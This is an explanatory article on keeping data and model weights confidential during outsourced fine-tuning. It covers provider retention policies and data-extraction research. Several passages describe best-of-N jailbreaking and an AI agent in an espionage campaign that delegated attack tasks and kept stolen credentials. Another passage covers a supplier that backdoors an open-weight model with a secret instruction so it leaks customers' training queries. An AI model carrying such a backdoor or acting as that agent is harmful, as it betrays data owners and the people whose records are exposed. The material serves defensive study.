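# Keeping models and training data confidential when language models are fine-tuned on sensitive data

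## Who can see the data and the model when fine-tuning is done by an outside service?

Fine-tuning trains an existing language model further on a smaller dataset to suit it to a task or field. A hospital might fine-tune a model on its discharge letters, or a bank on its fraud reports. Few organisations have the hardware and staff to do this alone, so they turn to a cloud company or the company that built the model, which usually means handing over sensitive records. If the model is a trade secret, its owner also worries about revealing it to the customer. Confidential fine-tuning refers to the contracts and techniques that let the two sides work together despite these concerns.

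Who can observe a fine-tuning job while it runs is a separate question from what the finished model reveals to its users, though people often confuse the two. A job that runs in complete secrecy can still produce a model that outputs patient records from its training data. The Amazon Web Services documentation page *Encryption of custom models* warns that fine-tuned models "can replay some of the fine tuning data" in their answers, and advises customers to filter out confidential material before training.

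### Weights and adapters

A language model consists mostly of a long list of numbers, called its weights. Software turns text into numbers and multiplies them by the weights, layer after layer, to predict the next piece of text. Anyone who has the weights can run and copy the model. OpenAI and Google therefore keep the weights of their main models secret, and such models are called "closed". Meta has published the weights of its Llama models, which makes them "open-weight". The base model is the model before fine-tuning.

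Fine-tuning can work with very little data. OpenAI's customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, sets a minimum of ten examples, each pairing a prompt with the desired answer, and reports improvements with 50 to 100 examples. The training software runs a few examples at a time through the model and keeps the intermediate values that each layer produces (the activations). It measures how far the prediction is from the desired answer, then works backwards through the layers to find which way each weight should move to reduce the error (the gradients), and adjusts the weights accordingly. It usually makes several passes over the dataset.

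Full fine-tuning changes every weight, which takes a lot of memory. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, put the figure at 1.2 terabytes for GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-weight model of 2020. Their alternative, low-rank adaptation, leaves the base model alone and trains a small addition to it. Take one weight matrix W with d rows and k columns. LoRA replaces it with

W + BA

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and r, the rank, is a small number. For an input x the layer now computes Wx + BAx. B starts out as all zeros, so the tuned model begins as an exact match of the base model, and training then changes only A and B. Together these small matrices make up the adapter.

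A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 16.8 million weights. With rank 16, B has 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 numbers and A has the same number, so together they have 131,072, or 0.8% of the original. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses rank 8, which halves the count. On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues adapted only some of the matrices, at rank 4, and the file saved for each task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

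The adapter is a separate file, which matters for confidentiality because it can be owned and stored separately from the base model and is of little use without it. But a host can easily merge the two by adding the adapter's update, BA, to the base model's weights, W, and storing the sum, which runs no slower than the original. Hu and colleagues point out that subtracting BA recovers the base model, which they offer as a convenient way to switch tasks. It also means that anyone with both the merged weights and the adapter can recover the base model.

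### Three parties and what they have to lose

The data owner supplies the sensitive dataset, the model owner holds the rights to a base model whose weights are secret, and the host operates the machines. *ObfuscaTune* (Frikha, Walha and colleagues, 2025) and *Confidential Inference Systems* (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, 2025), a design paper on running finished models confidentially, both start from these three roles.

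One organisation often has two of the roles. Google tunes its Gemini models on its own cloud, so it is both model owner and host. A hospital that trains in its own server room is both data owner and host. An open-weight model's base weights are already public, but the tuned version may still be secret, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that the organisation that adapted a model may count as its owner from then on. *VeilTune* (2026) covers a case where the base model is public and the model owner's only secret is an adapter. The adapter is trained on the data owner's private examples, but the data owner never sees it.

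Five things can be secret:

- the dataset, including the labels (a diagnosis, say, or a verdict of fraud)
- the base weights
- the adapter, or the full tuned weights
- the training code and settings
- the activations and gradients that the job produces on the way

Training code can be as valuable as the data. In Google Cloud's reinforcement fine-tuning for Gemini, the model generates answers and the customer supplies functions to score them. Some of these functions are Python code that runs in a sandbox on Google's side. A lender's function might contain its rule for scoring credit decisions, which would be valuable to its competitors.

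Activations and gradients contain information about the private records they are computed from, though they are easy to overlook because most are discarded when the job ends. Frikha and colleagues cite attacks that reconstruct text from its embedding, the list of numbers that represents the text inside the model. The attacker first needs a collection of texts paired with their embeddings from the same model, which is a good reason to control who can query it.

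### Four arrangements

Sending the data to the model's owner is the least work for the customer. At OpenAI, the customer uploads a file, picks a base model and gets back an identifier to use in later requests. OpenAI keeps the weights, as well as copies of the model saved from the last three passes over the data. OpenAI is closing this service. According to its *Deprecations*, organisations that had never fine-tuned lost access on May 7, 2026, and active customers will no longer be able to start new jobs from January 6, 2027, though their tuned models will run until OpenAI retires the base models. Google Cloud still tunes Gemini for customers.

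A customer can instead take an open-weight model and rent machines to train it on. Some customers rent bare machines and run their own code, while others use a managed service. AWS says it extended one such service to OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Alibaba's Qwen models in February 2026. Google Cloud offers both LoRA and full fine-tuning for models such as Llama 3.1 (*Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*). Because the original model's weights are public, the host doesn't need to keep them secret from the customer, but it still has the customer's dataset in its memory.

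The third possibility is to install a closed model on the customer's premises. The customer's records then never leave the building, but the model owner has to keep its model secret on someone else's premises. Google does this with Gemini on its Google Distributed Cloud, which can keep data encrypted even during processing, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. The technology news site IT-Online carried a vendor's description of its own product, which said that the Nvidia hardware involved prevents outsiders from viewing or changing the customer's prompts and fine-tuning data, and that the Gemini models are also protected from unauthorised access. In December 2026 AWS followed with models from Anthropic and OpenAI inside customers' own data centres, according to Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026).

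Who holds administrator rights on a machine matters more for confidentiality than where the machine is. A machine in the customer's own building may still be run partly by the vendor. Google Cloud, for example, advertises that Google Distributed Cloud relieves customers of managing infrastructure.

Finally, a third party can host the fine-tuning of a closed model on a private dataset. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku among the models that customers can tune on Amazon's computers. It also lists Amazon's own Nova models, which Amazon both owns and hosts, and Meta's Llama, whose base weights are public. So a customer of a single service can be in any of three of the four arrangements, depending on which model it picks.

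For Claude, AWS acts as an intermediary between the customer and Anthropic. AWS states in *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* that model providers cannot access the accounts where their models run, which would keep the customer's records from Anthropic. AWS also promises not to keep training data after the job ends, though it does store the tuned model. For requests to some newer models, *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes AWS keeping inputs and outputs for up to 30 days without sharing them with the model providers.

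In the table, a party "can read" an asset if it has the technical means under ordinary security, whatever its contract allows.

| Arrangement | Dataset | Base weights | Adapter or tuned weights | Training code and settings | Activations and gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model, tuned through its owner's interface | Data owner, model owner | Model owner | Model owner (the data owner can only send requests) | Model owner; data owner knows what it supplied | Model owner |
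| Open-weight model on rented machines | Data owner, host | Everyone | Host; data owner too, unless the service keeps the weights | Host; data owner too, if it runs its own code | Host; data owner too, if it runs its own code |
| Closed model on machines the customer runs | Data owner | Model owner, data owner | Data owner | Model owner, data owner | Data owner |
| Closed model and private data on a third party's machines | Data owner, host | Model owner, host | Host | Host; the other two know what they supplied | Host |

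Whoever runs the machines can read everything on them, so the choice of arrangement determines which party has to trust another. In the last row of the table, the data owner and the model owner both have to trust the same third party.

### Why ordinary encryption does not close the gap

Data can be at rest (stored on a disk), in transit (moving over a network) or in use (being processed). AWS, like most cloud companies, advertises encryption at rest and in transit. This prevents a thief who steals the disk or taps the cable from reading the data.

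Ordinary encryption can't protect the records or the model's weights while they are being used for training. Each layer of the model multiplies the numbers that represent a piece of text by its weights, and multiplying numbers encrypted this way gives a meaningless result. The software therefore has to decrypt the weights and each batch of records into memory, and it does so again on every pass over the data. Pattern Labs and Anthropic make the same point about the simpler case of running a model, where the computation needs full access to inputs, outputs and weights. On an ordinary machine, the operating system can read the decrypted records and weights in memory, and so can anyone who controls the operating system.

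A customer-managed key gives the customer useful control over the stored copy of its tuned model, but it doesn't stop the host from reading memory during a fine-tuning job. AWS lets a customer encrypt its tuned model with such a key, but Bedrock needs permission to use the key, including for decryption, before it can do any work. AWS describes how Bedrock obtains a standing grant for this. The customer can watch the log of requests and revoke the grant, after which Bedrock can no longer open the model.

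Several techniques can protect data in use. Homomorphic encryption allows computation on data without decrypting it, but in 2025 Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged it too immature for full-scale AI models. Secure multi-party computation lets several parties compute a result without showing each other their inputs, but Frikha and colleagues object that it slows the work too much and requires the parties to exchange too much data. Data can also be processed in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a computer that the hardware isolates so that the host's own software cannot read or alter what runs there.

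### Curious hosts and cheating hosts

How much protection a job needs depends on what the host might do. Frikha and colleagues assume an "honest-but-curious" cloud provider, which performs its task correctly but tries to learn the other parties' secrets. *VeilTune* calls this behavior semi-honest and assumes it of the data owner and the model owner as well. A semi-honest party can still choose its own inputs, so a data owner could slip public sentences into its training batches and use the responses to work out how the secret adapter behaves.

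A cheating host departs from the protocol. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, consider a provider that secretly delivers a worse service than the client paid for, builds a bias into the model, or plants a backdoor, meaning a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave. With a closed model, the client never sees the weights, so it has no direct way to check that the agreed training took place. Secrecy doesn't help with this, because a provider can keep a job fully confidential and still not carry out the training the client agreed to.

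An intruder who takes over the host's systems can see whatever the host can see of the fine-tuning job, and a dishonest administrator may already have that access. For most data owners, these are probably likelier threats than a large cloud company deliberately acting against its customers.

### Four requirements

Frikha and colleagues set out four requirements for any solution, and they make a handy yardstick:

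- Model confidentiality: the secret weights do not leak.
- Data confidentiality: the data does not leak.
- Utility: the tuned model performs about as well as it would without protection.
- Efficiency: computing time, memory use and communication stay acceptable.

Meeting all four of these requirements together is hard, though any one is easy to meet alone. Refusing to run the job, for example, keeps both the data and the model secret. Work on running models in the cloud has met the same difficulty, and *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) describes an "impossible trinity" of model privacy, performance and efficiency. According to Frikha and colleagues, every earlier approach failed at least one requirement. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change the result of training, leaves the weights unprotected and reduces accuracy. Computing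 on encrypted data can protect both the data and the model but is too slow.

The paper presents this list of criteria while arguing for its own method, which keeps a small part of the model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). It doesn't specify how much delay is "acceptable", and a bank that fine-tunes a model once a year can tolerate delays that would make a chat service unusable. The list also omits any check that the host did the job correctly, because the paper assumes a host that may look at the data but always does the work as agreed. To prevent attacks that query the finished model, the paper relies on letting only the data owner log in, which no longer protects the data if a hospital opens its model to patients.

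## What do contracts and ordinary cloud security protect, and where have they failed?

Most organisations that send records to a fine-tuning service rely on the provider's contract and on ordinary cloud security, meaning passwords, access rules and encryption of stored files and network traffic. These measures keep out other customers and most thieves. The provider can still read the data, though, and it can change its terms, as some of Anthropic's customers found in 2026.

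### Which closed models customers can still tune

OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning service. On July 2, 2026, it stopped accepting jobs from organisations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days, and on January 6, 2027, it will stop accepting new jobs from everyone. Eight days later it will retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and models tuned from them will stop working too. A customer who tunes GPT-4.1 in early January will therefore get little more than a week of use, unless OpenAI agrees to provide dedicated capacity. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a thread on the company's developer forum, one user with a tuned GPT-4.1 mini asked whether the money spent on it had been wasted.

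The customer never receives the tuned model's weights, so it can't take the model elsewhere. To replace the model, the customer has to either send the same sensitive dataset to another company, which creates another confidentiality risk, or train an open-weight model itself.

Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own cloud through its Foundry service. It extended fine-tuning of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini there for existing customers, and expected to be the only company offering it from April 2026. Alternatives for fine-tuning include Google's Gemini and, on Amazon's cloud, Nova and Claude 3 Haiku, released in March 2024.

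### What providers promise about uploaded data

The main providers promise not to train their own models on a customer's fine-tuning data without permission. OpenAI has had this rule since March 1, 2023 for data that customers send through its API. Sharing fine-tuning data with OpenAI is off by default, but an account owner can turn it on for some or all of an organisation's projects, so the setting is worth checking before uploading anything. Microsoft makes the same promise about training and adds that the data does not reach OpenAI or the other companies whose models it hosts in the same way. Google Cloud's service terms also rule out training on customer data without the customer's permission or instruction.

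Providers also reserve the tuned model for the customer. A post in the forum thread *Is the data I upload for fine-tuning used by OpenAI?* quotes a promise from OpenAI's website never to share a tuned model with other customers or use it to train other models. However, the customer may not get a copy of the model. Microsoft tells customers that they cannot download tuned models it serves through an interface.

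Providers differ more in how long they keep the data. AWS promises to discard the training data after a job. OpenAI keeps the uploaded file and the stored data from the job until the customer deletes them, though the customer can set an expiry date on the file. It also keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI thinks it necessary to prevent harm. Microsoft stores the file in the customer's own area of its cloud, in the same region as the rest of the customer's service, and lets the customer delete it at any time. Deleting the file doesn't change a model already trained on it.

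Some customers negotiate zero data retention (ZDR), under which the provider discards each prompt and answer once it has processed the request. OpenAI excludes both file uploads and fine-tuning jobs from ZDR. Anthropic keeps files uploaded through its Files API until the customer deletes them, even under ZDR. A training service has a practical reason to store the file, since it reads the same examples on every pass. But a hospital with ZDR for its chatbot could still have years of discharge letters stored at OpenAI if it uploaded them for fine-tuning.

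Providers also limit which employees can look at customer data. Microsoft's human reviewers see only prompts and answers that its monitoring software has flagged or that belong to a suspicious pattern. A manager has to approve their access, and reviewers for models deployed in the European Economic Area work there. Microsoft states these rules for prompts and answers but not for training files.

Approved customers can have this storage and human review switched off. They can then check that the "ContentLogging" setting reads "false". This can catch a configuration mistake, but it relies on Microsoft's report about its own system. An alternative to relying on the provider's word is remote attestation, a hardware-signed statement of which software a machine has loaded.

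Safety screening conflicts with confidentiality because providers check what customers train on. They do this because fine-tuning can remove a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. When OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning in August 2023, it said it passed training data through its moderation software and a filter based on GPT-4. Microsoft tests the tuned model for harmful answers and logs only whether the customer may deploy it. Screening software has to read the training data, so a service that hid the data from its own operator would have to screen it inside the protected part of the machine or not screen it at all.

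### Why the customer's own key doesn't lock the provider out

Like AWS, OpenAI lets customers control the encryption key for their stored data. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* describes this feature, Enterprise Key Management, as an extra layer of security. Customers could easily take this to mean that the provider can no longer read their files.

In the usual design, the service encrypts the dataset with a data key made for the purpose. It then encrypts the data key with the customer's master key, which stays inside a separate key-management system, and stores the locked data key next to the file. A fine-tuning job then goes like this:

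1. The service sends the locked data key to the key-management system.
2. That system checks that the customer has authorised the service, logs the request and sends back the unlocked data key.
3. The service decrypts the dataset and loads it into memory.
4. Training runs on the readable records.

From the third step until the job ends, the host can read the records in memory. If the customer revokes the key halfway through, the service can't unlock anything new, but the copy already in memory stays readable. The log records when the service used the key, but not which programs or people then read the data.

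The details of a particular service can weaken the protection further. Some of Microsoft's preview features don't support customer-managed keys. Microsoft also describes tuned models as encrypted at rest "when not deployed for inferencing", so this promise doesn't cover a deployed model.

A customer-managed key is still worth having because nobody can read the data on a stolen disk or a forgotten backup without the key. Destroying the key also makes every stored copy encrypted under it unreadable, including copies the customer doesn't know about.

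### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

The best-known dispute of 2026 over data retention concerned prompts and answers, not fine-tuning files, but it showed how a provider could narrow a promise that customers had planned around.

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it also introduced a new policy, *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Anthropic now keeps prompts and answers from its most capable models for 30 days, including when customers use those models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Most customers noticed no change because they had no zero-data-retention agreement. Organisations with such an agreement kept it for older Claude models but had to turn retention on to use Fable 5. They could do this in a separate workspace or, on Microsoft's cloud, a separate subscription.

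The earlier agreements still applied to Anthropic's older models, so the Chinese commentator AI寒武纪 went a little far in writing, in *反噬来了，英伟达限制使用 Anthropic 模型*, that the policy directly overturned them. But a bank that had negotiated zero retention and expected it to cover Anthropic's next model now had to choose between zero retention and that model.

Anthropic made the rule for safety reasons, because some attacks look harmless when each request is viewed alone. In "best-of-N jailbreaking", an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations on a prompt, hoping one will get past the model's safeguards. Espionage and extortion campaigns can spread their work over many sessions and accounts. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation against about 50 organisations in which an AI agent handed attack tasks to other agents and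 kept stolen credentials between sessions. Software that checks each request and then keeps no record of it would struggle to detect such a pattern.

This is a good argument for keeping some data for some time, but a weaker one for keeping it for 30 days. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* pointed out that Anthropic never justified that period. By default, Anthropic's staff can't read the retained conversations, but a small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain cases, such as when automated systems flag possible harm. A log that the reviewers can't alter records each access.

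Regulated companies objected anyway. Many have to tell their customers which outside companies hold their data, and update contracts whenever they add one. They may also restrict who can see legally privileged material or drug-safety reports, and an Anthropic reviewer would not qualify.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 19, 2026) previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. Prompts and answers stay on infrastructure the customer controls, or on OpenAI's machines encrypted with the customer's keys, while automated software looks for patterns across related requests. When the software finds a risk, OpenAI learns the type of activity and its severity but doesn't see the text. Axios contrasted the two companies' policies in its headline, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

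Anthropic announced its own answer on September 1. Its full name is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which press reports shorten to EFS. In Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the company says that it worked on the design with more than 100 customers. They can choose any of three options:

- storing the monitoring data in their own cloud account
- encrypting it with their own keys
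- having only automated systems review it, with no Anthropic staff involved

When the software finds signs of serious misuse, it alerts the customer, whose own staff investigate. Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, though customers pay their cloud company for the storage. As a stopgap, Anthropic offered eligible customers ZDR on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

The dispute drew wider attention two weeks after the announcement, when The Information published *Anthropic Data Fears Prompt Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen to Restrict Model Use*. Reuters summarised the article in *Palantir, Nvidia curb AI model use over data fears, The Information reports* (2026). Palantir, which sells data-analysis software, wanted an irrevocable guarantee of zero retention before it would offer Anthropic's models to its customers. Nvidia limited Anthropic's models to less sensitive tasks and used its own Nemotron models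 for internal work. The defence contractor Booz Allen Hamilton barred employees from using Anthropic's commercial model for proprietary cybersecurity work.

According to AI寒武纪, The Information also reported that Microsoft had restricted its employees' use of Fable and that a large American utility had dropped a plan to test it on core power infrastructure. All of this comes from one news report, which relied on people familiar with the matter. The companies that Reuters asked for comment did not immediately respond.

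Besides storage, customers worried that the labs would learn from their intellectual property. Anthropic and OpenAI both say that they don't train on business customers' data by default. They do collect metadata about how customers use their products, but *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* (Tom's Hardware) found little information on exactly what this metadata contains. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that, around the same time, OpenAI could not rule out that a mathematician's private research had helped its model solve part of the Navier–Stokes problem.

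By late November EFS was in public beta on Anthropic's own platform and on Amazon's and Google's clouds, with Microsoft's to follow. The alerts contain no prompts or answers, according to Pogorelec, and customers of Amazon Bedrock and Google get the safeguards from the cloud company itself, so the data never leaves its systems.

CX Today's headline, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, overstates the change. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which now includes Fable 5.2, still sets a default of at least 30 days' retention. Anthropic also reserves the right to change or withdraw the temporary zero data retention (ZDR) option, whereas Palantir wanted an irrevocable guarantee. OpenAI can similarly make particular models ineligible for ZDR for particular customers if it gives written notice. Its staff may then read content that its software has flagged if OpenAI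 is investigating severe risks.

Under both EFS and Private Safety Processing, the provider's software still reads the customer's text. The customer gains control over where the text is stored afterwards and which people can look at it. For many banks, that control is enough to satisfy their regulators, but it depends on the provider running the software it says it runs.

A company that won't accept 30 days of storage for its prompts has reason to be cautious about fine-tuning. A training file collects the most useful examples of the company's work in one place, and OpenAI keeps the file until someone deletes it.

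### When the platform has a hole in it

A provider can honor its contract and still have a security flaw that allows unauthorized access. *ModeLeak* (2024) reports two such flaws that Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, found in Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for training and running models.

One flaw involved custom jobs, in which Vertex AI runs the customer's own training code. Google's system ran this code under a service account, which is an identity for software instead of a person. The account had far wider permissions than the job needed. By putting their own commands into a job, the researchers could take over that identity and reach all the data services in the project, the unit Google's customers use to group their work. Someone with permission to launch a training job could therefore read datasets they were not meant to see.

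To exploit the other flaw, the researchers uploaded and deployed a model containing malicious code. They could then copy the other tuned models in the same project, including the adapters of fine-tuned language models. An attacker would not have needed an account. They could have published a tempting model and waited for a data scientist at the target company to import it.

Google fixed both problems after Unit 42 reported them. The attack stayed within one customer's project, so it did not expose one company's models to another. A customer-managed key would probably not have stopped the attack, because Google's storage system decrypts files automatically for any identity with permission to read them, and the researchers had taken over such an identity.

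*SAPwned* (2024) describes a more serious kind of failure in SAP AI Core, a service for training and running models. Researchers at the security company Wiz ran a training job as ordinary customers, got around the job's network restrictions, and reached shared storage that held other customers' code and training datasets. They also found a way to gain administrator rights over the underlying cluster of machines. SAP fixed the flaws before Wiz published, and Wiz said the research had not compromised any customer's data.

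Researchers found the vulnerabilities in both cases, and neither company reported a theft. That is only partly reassuring, because an attacker who found the same vulnerabilities would have had good reason to keep quiet. Fine-tuning services are difficult to secure because they run code and models that customers supply, often on machines that many customers share.

### What the law requires

Laws on personal data generally allow an organisation to use an outside service, provided that the right contract is in place. Under Article 28 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data (the controller) may only choose a processor that offers sufficient guarantees of security. The contract must oblige the processor to:

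- act only on the controller's documented instructions
- bind its staff to confidentiality
- delete or return the data at the end of the service, as the controller chooses
- allow audits

A processor also needs the controller's authorisation before it brings in another processor. This helps explain why companies that handle other people's data had to do so much work to add Anthropic to their vendor lists.

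The GDPR has no general ban on storing proprietary data, although CX Today reports that regulated companies could not adopt Fable because such storage breaches the regulation. The GDPR covers only personal data, and it lets a processor store that data for a legitimate purpose under a proper contract. The harder issue is whose purpose the storage serves. Under Article 28, a provider that decides for itself why and how to use the data becomes a controller for that use, with all of a controller's duties. Training its own models on a hospital's letters would be a clear example. Retention to catch misuse is less clear, since it protects both the customer and the provider. The duty to delete may also apply to a tuned model if the model is itself personal data, which depends on how much of its training data can be recovered from it.

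US health-privacy rules under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) require a hospital to sign a business associate agreement before a service handles patient records on its behalf. The service must protect the records, report breaches, hold its subcontractors to the same restrictions and, where feasible, return or destroy the records when the contract ends. The Department of Health and Human Services applies these requirements even to a cloud company that stores only encrypted records without the key. OpenAI signs such agreements and lets health customers use certain functions even where it retains data, but it lists fine-tuning as ineligible for those arrangements. A hospital therefore can't assume that an agreement covering its chatbot also covers a training file.

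The US Defend Trade Secrets Act protects information only if its owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret, and the EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive has a similar test. This requirement applies to both a bank's fraud rules and a model owner's weights. Sharing them with a service under a strict confidentiality clause can be consistent with reasonable measures, but uploading them under terms that nobody has read makes the claim harder to defend. The owner can sue whoever leaks or steals a secret, but information that has become generally known is no longer a trade secret.

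## Can the training data be recovered from the finished model, and what prevents it?

A customer can delete its training file after fine-tuning, but the tuned model may still contain parts of it. Language models sometimes retain training examples closely enough for others to recover them, which researchers call memorisation. Each training step makes the examples in the batch more probable, and after several passes over a small dataset, the model can become more likely to produce one phone number than any other after a particular sentence.

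Membership inference means working out whether a record that the attacker already has was in the training data. This alone can do harm. If a clinic tunes a model on letters to its HIV patients, anyone who can tell that a person's letter was in the dataset has learnt that person's diagnosis. Extraction means getting the model to output text that the attacker did not have. *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (Marek, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) defines a piece of text as extractable with k tokens of context (tokens are words or fragments of words) if some prompt of k tokens makes the model produce that text next when the software always chooses the most probable token.

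### Telling whether a record was used

The simplest way to test whether a text was in the training data is to measure how well the model predicts it, since models usually predict their training examples better than new text. But any model can predict a standard legal disclaimer, so this test raises many false alarms. Better attacks compare the tuned model with its base model, which anyone can download if it is open-weight. *LoRA-Leak* (2025) found that this comparison strengthened most existing attacks on models tuned with LoRA.

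Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, improved on this by looking only at the tokens that the tuned model gets wrong. The correct token has a low probability there, so training on that text gives it a strong push upwards. Where the model is already right, there is little left to push. At each wrong position the attacker calculates

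δ = log p_tuned(correct token) − log p_base(correct token)

The attacker then divides the total of the increases by the total of the decreases. For example, changes of +0.6, +0.3 and −0.1 give 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, which suggests a training example, while changes of +0.2, +0.1 and −0.3 give 0.3 / 0.3 = 1, which is not evidence of one. The attack requires one run through each model and no training, but it needs the tuned model's token probabilities, which many chat services don't show.

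To compare full fine-tuning with LoRA, Ilić and colleagues tuned three models on passages from news articles. They set the attack to raise a false alarm on 1% of unused passages, so blind guessing would also find 1% of the training passages. It found far more:

| Model | Found after full fine-tuning | Found after LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million weights) | 82.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion) | 98.6% | 7.7% |
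| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 99.0% | 17.6% |

LoRA makes a large difference to how much leaks, but the difference shrinks as the model grows. The result also depends on the data. On another news collection, the same attack found 46.7% of the passages used to tune Llama 2 with LoRA. Ilić and colleagues tried only one LoRA setting, so other ranks could leak more or less.

More passes over the data expose more of it. In a smaller test with GPT-2-XL and full fine-tuning, the attack found 54.1% of the training passages after one pass and 90.2% after three. Stopping early therefore reduces the exposure but does not prevent it.

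### Getting the text back out

An attacker who knows the words that precede a secret can try to extract it by prompting the model with them. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) describes such a test with phone numbers. Llama-3.2-1B correctly completed 33.5% of the numbers that had appeared only once in its fine-tuning data, and Qwen-2.5-1.5B completed 44.8%. Qwen completed over 94% of the numbers that had appeared five times.

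Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, measured the effect of repetition more systematically. They planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers among 75,000 ordinary examples, each appearing 1 to 50 times, and fine-tuned four small models with LoRA for three passes over the data. Llama-3.2-1B leaked 16.4% of the planted items that appeared five times, 64.4% at ten repetitions and 94.7% at twenty. Gemma-2-2B leaked 88.1% at ten repetitions, while Gemma-3-1B leaked almost none at ten but 61.7% at fifty.

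Different secrets appeared at each frequency, so the researchers also tested Gemma-2-2B with the same 50 secrets throughout. The model completed none of them after one appearance, 36% after five and 98% after fifty.

In the first study, Llama-3.2-1B leaked a third of the phone numbers that appeared only once in the training data. In the second, it leaked very little of the data that was rarely repeated. The training settings probably explain much of this difference, since Noor and colleagues used a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) well below what is common for LoRA. Whatever the reason, an organisation can't judge its risk from the base model alone.

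Studies also disagree somewhat about how much repetition matters under LoRA. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (Wang and Li, 2025) found that LoRA memorises much less than full fine-tuning, and that duplicates and model size lack the strong effect they have in full fine-tuning. But Noor and colleagues used LoRA for all their models, and repetition still made most of them leak heavily. Adapter size matters too. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues, 2026) found that higher-capacity adapters are more prone to memorising text that looks random, which is worrying if the training data contains account numbers or passwords.

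Repetition is common in real records. A patient's phone number may be at the top of every letter, and an employee's email signature may appear thousands of times. Removing exact duplicate records won't remove these repeats, because the surrounding text differs each time.

A strong membership signal doesn't identify which secrets a model will output. Noor and colleagues tested whether three membership and memorisation scores could separate the planted secrets that the models output from those they didn't. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best reached 0.69 and a recent membership attack only 0.54. To find out whether its data can be extracted, an organisation has to try extracting it.

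The usual way to test whether training data can be recovered is to plant invented secrets, called canaries, in the data before training and then attack the finished model. Mitchell and colleagues had a language model write 6,000 unusual but plausible emails, put half into the training data and kept the other half for comparison. Because the canaries are made up, staff can read them and repeat them as often as they like without exposing anyone. The researchers recommend planting them in the run that produces the real model. They warn that a good result is necessary but often not sufficient for calling a model private, since a better attack may still succeed.

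### When the supplier of the base model is dishonest

In the studies above, models memorise training data by accident. *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) considers a supplier that deliberately prepares an open-weight model so that the supplier can later steal the data customers train it on. The customer downloads the weights, tunes the model on its own servers and puts it online. The supplier has no direct access to the dataset or the tuned weights, and only needs to send ordinary requests to the finished model.

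Before releasing the model, the supplier trains it to respond to a secret instruction by repeating a user's query from its training data. The supplier uses its own data for this, but the model learns a more general link between the instruction and whatever queries it has been trained to predict. When the customer fine-tunes the model, those queries change but the link remains, so the secret instruction now makes the model repeat the customer's queries.

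This works only if fine-tuning teaches the model the queries. The training software can measure the prediction error (the loss) on the answer alone or on both the query and the answer. The study used TRL, a popular training library from Hugging Face, with its default setting, which counted both. The model then also learns to predict the customer's queries, although the customer only wants good answers.

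Zhang and colleagues tested four models with between 3 and 32 billion weights, two from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama. As the customer's private data, they used either 5,000 examples of general instructions or 5,000 that included finance questions. Almost none of these queries appeared in the supplier's own data. In practical settings, where the attacker had to guess how the queries began, the attack recovered up to 76.3% of the 5,000 queries word for word. Guessing was fairly easy because 88.5% of the queries in the general dataset and 96.4% in the finance one began with one of 50 common words.

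Under ideal conditions, the attack recovered 94.9% of the queries from the largest model, Qwen2.5-32B. In this setting, the attacker knew every opening word in the dataset and how many queries began with each, and could collect 200 outputs per query. Larger models generally leaked more. The preparation didn't reduce the models' scores on a standard test of general knowledge by more than a point, so a customer comparing benchmark results wouldn't notice it.

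An ordinary base model also leaked training data, but much less than a prepared one. With Qwen2.5-7B, asking for training queries recovered 9.1% of them from the ordinary model and 39.6% from the prepared one in the same test.

The researchers then tried several defences. The table gives the average overlap between the model's outputs and real queries, counted from the first word. An overlap of 100% means an exact copy.

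| Defence | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8% | 43.3% |
| Tuning with LoRA | 30.6% | 40.0% |
| Rounding the finished weights to 8 bits | 30.2% | 46.3% |
| Adding safety examples to the training data | 33.9% | 39.8% |
| Leaving queries out of the loss | 5.2% | not tested |

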